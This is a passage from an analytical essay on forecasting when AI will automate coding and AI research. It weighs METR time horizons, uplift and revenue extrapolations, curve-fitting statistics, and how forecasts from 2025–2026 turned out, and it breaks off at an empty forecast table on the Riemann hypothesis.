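Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or it might need no manager at all. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so they provide no evidence for either reading. Thomas Kwa of METR, the first author of the original time-horizon paper, thought coding would stop being the main bottleneck in research at horizons far shorter than three years.

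The forecasters used the horizon anyway because they considered it the best single piece of evidence on when AIs will automate coding. It covers several years of models and is still being measured. They also guessed that extrapolated trends have a better record than intuition. This is a fair reason to prefer extrapolation to an unaided guess, but the choice of T is still a guess.

### Kwa's model without a time horizon

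Kwa's solution was to leave the time horizon out of his model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes the model, which has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He objected in particular to the parameter that controls how quickly horizon doublings speed up, which could move the forecast date for AC from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to estimate well.

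Kwa's model follows f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AIs can do. AIs work so fast that their share takes no time, and people spend all of theirs on the rest, so labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That is twofold when f is 50% and a hundredfold when f is 99%. The share depends on effective compute, E:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

Here E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AIs can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress turns into automation. Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Under his range for v, effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise f from 50% to 73%.

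By the same formula, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa put annual growth at 2.6-fold for compute and fivefold for software efficiency, which makes effective compute grow thirteenfold a year. At that constant rate, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full simulation also accounts for automation speeding up research, improvements becoming harder to find, and compute and staff growing more slowly after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

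The model leaves out several things that could make progress faster: superexponential growth in horizons, AIs reaching 100%, and AIs getting better than people at choosing experiments. It still reaches 99% in the early 2030s, which is some evidence that the AI Futures Model's forecasts don't depend entirely on its more dramatic assumptions. But v, one of the two inputs that affect the date most, is no easier to observe than a sufficient horizon. METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses from about 15 hours of work. Kwa also thought it impractical to test the model on earlier years, since AIs did very little AI research before 2025.

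### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon. Its favourite extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, which is the extra output. They assume that this grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at AC and D is the doubling time of the extra output, the wait is

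m = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. The extra output, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues arrive at a date of May 2028.

The required level matters much less here than it does for the time horizon. The group's full model uses an uplift of 32 at AC instead of 20, which would delay the arrival date by less than four months. The main weakness is the estimate of today's uplift. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but believed these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 in August gives an arrival date of September 2027, while 1.04,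 which he regarded as roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

The doubling time comes from similar reports. The output multiplier in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra output grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Staff may well exaggerate, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerate the extra output by the same factor. However, the two surveys weren't quite alike, since the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought progress was slower.

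A reader of the update raised a more basic problem. A tool that makes programmers 20 times as fast produces nothing without programmers, so a large uplift doesn't show that a company could do without them. In the full model, the forecasters use today's uplift and its growth rate to fit a curve for the share of coding tasks that AIs can do, then read off the point where AIs can do all of them. This links uplift to replacement only if AIs become able to do the hardest tasks on the schedule the curve implies.

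The other new method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project compared the leading AI developer's yearly revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. The project expected revenue growth to slow and assumed that revenue was now growing five- to sevenfold a year, then guessed the leading company's yearly revenue when it reached AC. At that pace, a tenfold error in the guess moves the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company spends on customers instead of research.

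Each forecaster combined the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift, and adjusted the result by judgement. The dates are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
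| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and ran them through the same model of AI research. Lifland and colleagues found the agreement somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo said that he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. But they acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher milestone to 2027, after METR estimated a speed-up in AI research that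 even Kokotajlo's August distribution had given less than a 4% chance.

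## How far a fitted trend can be trusted

A forecast from a trend line can be wrong because the measurements scatter around the line, because the estimated slope is off, or because progress doesn't follow that kind of curve. Statisticians can estimate the error from scatter and from a bad slope. Using the wrong kind of curve can cause much larger errors, and past data often don't show that the curve is wrong.

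### Scatter and slope

METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. In METR's note on the limitations of time horizons, one of its researchers admitted having no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a factor of two represents about four months of progress. Adding tasks helps. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the top of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the range for the next model was wider again, partly because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) gives METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 6 to 98 hours, around an estimate of 14.5. The ends of that interval are four doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress.

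The statistical method matters too, especially for 80% horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, accounts for some one-hour tasks being much harder than others. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, against METR's 42. METR staff replied that their method already captures most of this effect. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The reanalysis and the statistician's model are both careful and use nearly the same data, but their 80% horizons differ by roughly four doublings, a large gap for anyone who forecasts from them.

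A forecast also depends on whether deviations from the trend last. METR fits a regression line, which treats every deviation as temporary, so a model far above the line has little effect on the forecast for the next one. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which the measure moves each period by an average amount (the drift) plus a random amount, and later progress starts from the resulting level. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the falling costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and polyester, and found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average than regression forecasts, especially over short periods. Time horizons probably have both temporary deviations, such as measurement errors, and lasting ones, such as real advances in training methods.

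For a random walk, the size of the forecast error follows from a short calculation. Let K be the standard deviation of the surprises, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from m past steps and forecasts τ steps ahead. The τ surprises still to come add up to a variance of τK². The estimated drift is an average over m steps, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies that drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together they give

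error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With four-month steps, two years of data (m = 6) and a forecast one year ahead (τ = 3), the bracket is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5, so the standard deviation of the error is K√4.5, or about 2.1K. If K is half a doubling, the standard deviation is about one doubling, or four months of progress. Two-thirds of the variance comes from future surprises, which more past data cannot reduce.

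This assumes the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same six steps multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3 here. The expected squared error rises from 4.5 to 7.5, and the typical error rises to 2.7 times the estimated K. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Past steps used | Typical error one year ahead (3 steps) | Typical error four years ahead (12 steps) |
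|---|---|---|
| 4 (16 months) | 4.0K | 12.0K |
| 6 (2 years) | 2.7K | 7.7K |
| 12 (4 years) | 2.1K | 5.4K |
| 24 (8 years) | 1.9K | 4.4K |

As a forecast reaches further ahead, the error from misestimating the slope grows faster than the error from accumulated surprises. The two are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the time span of the data, m, and beyond that the slope error is larger.

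Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, the errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so surprises cancelled out less often than if they were independent. Doubling the 7.5 in the example to 15 and taking the square root gives a typical error of about 3.9K.

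They also found that technologies that improved faster were more erratic, with a K of roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If that pattern held for AI, a horizon that doubles three times a year would have a K of more than two doublings a year. METR's trend has been much smoother so far. But none of the 53 technologies improved nearly as fast, so it is hard to know whether the pattern applies to AI.

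### Old data or recent data

A trend fitted only to recent data reflects the current pace better, but its slope is less certain. Farmer and Lafond got the best forecasts for their 53 technologies from the longest records they compared, 16 years of changes, because the pace of improvement was steady enough for old data to stay useful. The pace of AI progress seems to have changed around 2024, so including data from 2019 to 2023 makes the estimated slope more precise but may pull it toward a pace that no longer holds.

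METR's January estimates of the time horizon's doubling time were 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The last estimate is the most current but rests on the fewest models. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted METR's results since 2023 and found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval from 102 to 154. Across that interval, the horizon would grow about fivefold to twelvefold in a year and would take 17 to 26 months to get from 5 hours to one working month.

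Even at the fast end of the interval, the trend line does not reach month-long tasks within a year of the 5-hour measurement. The interval is probably too narrow, though, because Malo and colleagues' resampling accounts for variation between models but not for METR's choice of tasks.

### Three curves through the same points

So far the horizon has been growing exponentially, at a constant average rate. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, starts out in almost the same way and then levels off at a ceiling. In its commonest form, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

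k × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When y is 1% of L, growth is still 99% as fast as k, so the curve is nearly impossible to tell from an exponential. A superexponential curve bends the other way.

All three curves in the table start at a horizon of 5 hours with a doubling time of four months. The sigmoid has a ceiling of 500 hours. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

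| Months ahead | Sigmoid | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.9 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 | 37 hours | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| 24 | 196 hours | 320 hours | about 2,100 hours |
| 36 | 419 hours | 2,560 hours | about 19 million hours |

After a year, the highest of the three curves is only 1.4 times the lowest, a smaller gap than METR's error bars for a single model. After three years, the curves differ widely. The choice of curve therefore matters more for more distant milestones. The curves reach one working month after 22, 20 and 16 months, so none reaches it within the coming year. The exponential reaches one working year (2,000 hours) after 35 months and the superexponential after 24, but the sigmoid never reaches it.

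The reanalysis of METR's results fitted four shapes to the data: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that can bend upwards and one that levels off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
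| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

These dates are late partly because they appear to be based on a month of 730 calendar hours instead of 167 working hours. A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis left out models from before 2024, and expected only a straight line and a slight upward bend to fit the whole record since 2019. The reanalysis's author added the older models and still found little difference in how well the curves fit. None of the smooth curves fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

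The choice of scale also affects the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AIs, so the trend in hours could bend upwards and later straighten out even if ability rose steadily. They don't challenge the finding that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But a forecaster who takes a bend in the line as evidence of acceleration should check that it also appears on other scales.

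### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Everyone in this debate agrees that exponential growth eventually stops, but it is hard to work out when. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate and almost none about whatever will slow it down. In its extreme example, a process grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Two such processes with ceilings of 1,000 and 1 million follow the same path until the first reaches 500, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then couldn't distinguish them.

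Software will still fit a logistic curve to such data and report a ceiling, because the curve slows down in a fixed way and a tiny early bend determines the rest of it. If the real process slows down differently, or the bend is noise, the reported ceiling is worthless. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point (where growth in the total starts to slow) kept landing close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived.

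Forecasters have made this mistake with real epidemics. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed analysis predicted a final total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times that. Predictions of peak oil have also failed repeatedly, even though oil is finite and the data are good.

### The sigmoid dispute of 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. METR had dismissed a sigmoid in its original paper because its own fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

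That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the error in its logarithm. On their measure, a 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes counts heavily, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's adds almost nothing to the total, because GPT-2's horizon was only seconds long. The sigmoid therefore mostly describes the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair, and that they had tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

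Their second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the reasoning training that began in 2024. They proved that when several technologies mature one after another and their effects multiply, the total grows exponentially at first, then keeps growing at a declining rate, and levels off once the last technology has matured. On this account, AI progress looked exponential because reasoning training arrived just as the gains from older methods were running out. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projection stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

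The simple sigmoid failed almost immediately. Its inflection point, June 2025, fell between the releases of o3 (a horizon of 92 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes). A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling was roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, though with a wide interval, and Ge and colleagues' data stopped just before that model. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was then estimated at 14.5 hours, later corrected to 12. Even the lower bound of the first estimate's interval, 6 hours, was above the ceiling.

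The two-part model lasted longer, but it also seems to have failed. After June 2026 each of its two factors could at most double, so the total could grow less than fourfold. METR's seven-month trend, which the model roughly matched until then, stood at about 5 hours that June, so the model's implied ceiling is below 20 hours. METR's November estimate for the newest models was about 40 hours, though on a different set of tasks. Ge and colleagues could reply that they expected a plateau only if breakthroughs stopped. They had also said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that people who know the field should judge whether to expect another breakthrough. The argument later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML under a blunter title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a stronger claim than the failed curves can support.

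The blogger Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He agreed that every exponential ends, as when the world airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. But he argued that people who expect a trend to flatten tend to expect it right away. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters have repeatedly predicted the same for solar power's growth. Alexander gave the Pennsylvania analysis first place in his "hall of fame" of such predictions, with a chart comparing the next model's result with the projected curve.

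This is a good reply to anyone who uses a sigmoid to argue that a plateau is certain. Ge and colleagues also made a more modest point, that METR's data couldn't establish continued exponential growth either. The reply is weaker against that point, because one wrong estimate of the ceiling shows only that the ceiling, if there is one, is higher.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander prefers to predict the end of a trend by understanding its causes. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when it will peak. For a trend nobody understands, he falls back on what he calls Lindy's Law, that the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

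The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same rule in 1993. If a process has lasted for a time A, the probability that it lasts at least another Y × A is

1 / (1 + Y)

Setting Y to 1 gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining time equals the trend's current age. The mean is infinite, so it would be misleading to say the trend lasts that much longer "on average". Alexander counted about seven years since 2019, when the rapid scaling-up of AI models began. On that count, the probability that the trend lasts at least two more years is 1/(1 + 2/7), or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner.

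The rule assumes that the observer arrived at a random moment in the life of the trend and has no other information about how long such trends last. For example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for the observer to arrive just before an eruption.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that half of all processes under way at a random moment are in the first half of their lives, but notes that this applies to processes of unknown age. An observer who knows a process's age can rule out any shorter total lifetime, and the probabilities of the remaining lifetimes depend entirely on what the observer believed about lifetimes beforehand. Gott's rule follows only if the chance of surviving to a given age halves whenever the age doubles, whether the ages are in days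 or centuries. Caves therefore recommends the rule only for processes with no identifiable time scale.

Caves uses the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Treating 30 clubs as equally likely to win each year gave them 26%. They did win in 2005, though that proves little by itself. The second method is better because it uses knowledge of how baseball works.

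AI also has time scales, because companies need years to build data centres and can't multiply their spending indefinitely. Alexander mentions that forecasters who model these inputs think scaling can continue at its current rate for a few more years, and he offers the rule to people who don't trust those forecasters. The random-moment premise is also doubtful, since people started asking how long the trend would last because it had become so striking.

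Choosing the starting date is another problem, because Alexander's rule depends on how long ago the trend last changed shape. If AI progress sped up in 2024, as METR's and Epoch AI's data suggest, the present trend was only about two years old when he wrote. The chance of another change within a year is then one in three instead of one in eight. The rule also doesn't indicate which way the trend will change. A slowdown would make a rule-out argument safer, while a further speed-up could invalidate it.

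### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A better way to compare curves is to fit them to part of the record and see how well they predict the rest. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves and four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. The analysts fitted each curve to the early results, recorded its errors on later ones, then added one more result and repeated this. They mainly compared errors over the following six months.

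The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models without reasoning training and one for models with it. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows an AI only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change.

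A trend can accelerate once without being superexponential. Two straight lines describe a single change of pace followed by steady growth, so a forecaster who extends the second line gets a constant doubling time. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't pin down the growth rate. The two-line fit also benefits somewhat from hindsight, because the analysts already knew that reasoning models were a sensible place to split the data.

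The test offers little evidence about a coming plateau. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, and only the models made of separate straight lines could have shown a slowdown. The others had to be straight or bend upwards. Including a sigmoid wouldn't have helped much, because over six months a sigmoid well below its ceiling makes nearly the same predictions as an exponential.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

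The timelines forecast published with AI 2027 gave considerable weight to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Besides the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, the forecasters had two main reasons. They expected AIs to eventually beat people at projects of every length, which requires an infinite time horizon, and they thought that as tasks get longer, each further increase in length may require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires planning, debugging and recovering from mistakes, but someone who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one.

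If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months. Starting from 5 hours, the curve reaches one working year after 24 months and 130 working years after 32. With a constant four-month doubling time, those dates would be 28 months apart. The required horizon therefore matters much less, but the forecast now depends on how quickly doubling times shrink, which is just as hard to observe. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months.

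An argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite also doesn't establish when the line starts to bend. It may stay almost straight until horizons reach several months. The skills argument is open to a similar doubt, because long projects bring problems that short ones don't, such as changing goals and mistakes that go unnoticed for weeks.

The data don't show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. METR's original paper tried fitting a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. According to Ge and colleagues, the exponential fitted much better, though only on models up to early 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve of this kind to newer results, but the estimated date of infinity stayed almost exactly where the starting assumptions had put it. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months doesn't settle the question either,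 because shrinking doubling times can give the same average. If the first doubling takes four months and each of the next two takes 10% less time than the one before, the three also average about 3.6 months.

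## How short-term forecasts from trends turned out in 2025 and 2026

Several curves fit METR's past results about equally well, so a better test of trend extrapolation is how forecasts for specific dates turned out. Forecasters published many for 2025 and 2026, mostly about benchmark scores and time horizons. Some also gave dates for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, although there was no trend from which to extrapolate those dates.

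### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

Late in 2024, the forecasting group Sage asked people to predict AI progress over the following year. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, to reach 88% by the end of 2025. It reached 81%, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Respondents also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

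Ajeya Cotra took part and made both errors. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark, and she expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion in combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve), but they reached about $30.5 billion. Part of that miss came from the starting figure. Cotra expected revenue to nearly quadruple from Sage's 2024 figure of $4.5 billion, which a friend of hers later estimated at $6.4 billion. The same growth from the higher figure gives $24 billion, which would remove more than half of her error on a logarithmic scale.

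The benchmark she underestimated was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after she registered her forecast, OpenAI announced a model that raised the best score from roughly 2% to 24%. The benchmark was less than two months old, so it had no history to extrapolate.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and described its scenario almost month by month, so its authors could later compare it with events. For each quantity, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. A milestone that the scenario places 20 months after publication would arrive after about 31 months at 65% of the pace and 27 months at 75%.

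The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. It also predicted too early a date for the leading company's $500 billion valuation, June 2025, which OpenAI had reached by October. But it slightly underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion when OpenAI's was about $20 billion. Most of its descriptions of how people would use AI held up well.

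The overall figure of 65% depends on several choices the graders made. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse method. The time horizon forecast can likewise be judged about right or about 50% too fast, depending on which version is graded. METR's 80% horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published with it, which contained an error.

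The grades can also change quickly. In February the authors judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. By November, METR was estimating that research at Anthropic had sped up about twofold. This surprised the AI Futures Project, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) placed it several months ahead of the scenario.

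In *AI 2027*, AIs go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. A difference of ten percentage points in the estimated pace of past progress therefore moves the end of the scenario by about half a year.

### Time horizons at the end of 2026

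On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record then was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because the recent pace might be faster.

Over twelve months, her three figures correspond to doubling times of about 7.3, 5.2 and 3.9 months. She therefore gave only about a one-in-five chance that horizons would keep doubling every four months or faster.

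Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's corrected estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours. Even if horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months, they would have reached 32 hours ten months later. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. By March she no longer thought it very plausible that AIs would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by then.

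Faisal reported that the newest models in November had a horizon of about one working week. If that means 40 hours, the outcome so far is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five, so the forecast was low but not badly so. Her March guess now looks too high by at least 1.3 doublings, although it was about what AIs could do, not what METR would be able to measure.

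METR staff gave forecasts in an informal poll late in 2025, when the longest horizon METR had published was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Twelve of them gave an average chance of 68% that METR would report a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average chance of 29% that it would report one above 32 hours. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that matches both averages has a median of about 22 hours and a standard deviation of one doubling. That median was far above the trend of doubling every seven months, which gave about 10 hours, and one commenter objected that it was far above trend. But it was below the trend of doubling every four months, which gave more than 25 hours.

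The March result of 12 hours left both of the poll's questions open. Based on the November result, the answer to both is yes, if METR's enlarged suite counts as the same measure. The staff had foreseen that difficulty and gave roughly a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer. In May, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so for much of the year even the lower threshold was at the limit of what METR could measure.

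| Forecast | Central figure for the end of 2026 | Error against 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, November 2025 | 16 hours | 1.3 doublings too low |
| METR staff, late 2025 | about 22 hours | 0.9 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours | at least 1.3 doublings too high |

Extending the four-month trend for a year from Opus 4.5 would have given 39 hours, closer than any forecast in the table. The seven-month trend would have given 16 hours, and METR's fastest estimate, a doubling every 2.9 months, would have given 85, but nobody knew in January which of the three to extend. The lowest and highest of these results are 2.4 doublings apart, compared with 1.4 between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles.

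Some of the error did not come from extrapolation. In February 2026, shortly before METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, one forecaster asked his Twitter followers to guess them. The average guesses were 7.9 hours for the Anthropic model and 8.7 for OpenAI's. METR's corrected estimates were about 12 and 5.8 hours, so the first guess was too low and the second too high, each by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings, and the guesses put the models in the wrong order. Cotra's error on a forecast for the whole year was hardly larger, which suggests that a good part of her error may have come from differences between individual models and from measurement noise.

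METR's worst case for OpenAI's models, 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, did better, as expected of a forecast designed to be hard to exceed. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex was at less than half of that. But Anthropic's model was already at 12 hours that month, so the same bound for the whole industry would have been nearly reached with two months to go.

### Greenblatt's revisions

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029. He thought much larger training runs might produce unusually fast progress that year, perhaps a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered the probability to 15%, noting that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before but had not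 included a very large jump.

He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, reaching two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. That rate implies about 15 hours in November 2026, compared with METR's 40. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 80 hours around March 2027, some ten months ahead of his forecast. One reader had asked at the time whether he was making too much of a single release, since OpenAI might have cared more about making GPT-5 cheap to run than about setting a record.

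By April 2026 he had almost doubled the probability again, to a little under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that several models in a row had beaten his expectations. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. The new estimate is for the point at which a company would do better to lose its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, a slightly weaker milestone than the one he had used before. He gave about 26% for full automation.

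Greenblatt's largest error concerned software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results AIs can check easily and cheaply. He had expected the 50% horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By March he thought it was about 20 times as long, and that a factor well over 100 was plausible. When he tried two such projects, AIs did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on them with little guidance, though the code was poor. He had not accounted for how much an AI can do by writing its own tests and correcting its work against them for as long as necessary. He could not have seen this from METR's trend line, which averages over a different mix of tasks.

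Over 15 months, his probability for the same date fell from 25% to 15%, then rose to roughly 26%. He describes his own numbers as unstable on reflection. The last two changes were both reactions to the latest models, and a forecaster who had ignored those releases would have ended up with nearly the same probability.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By the summer of 2026, AI progress had exceeded forecasts most in mathematics. In January Cotra had also listed ten tasks in five fields. She gave AIs about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. When she scored them in August, AIs had clearly done two of the likely ones. They had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The only unlikely task they may have done was in mathematics, where they had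 settled more than a dozen open questions but perhaps couldn't yet write up a publishable paper on their own. She judged that AIs were reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but added that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AIs.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines of computer-checkable code the next day.

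Hardly anyone had forecast a proof so soon. The forecasts in the table come from Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, and from Manifold, a prediction market with play money. They include Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* and another Manifold market listed by the aggregator Coinrithm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the July estimate, and the last two are from Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

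| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
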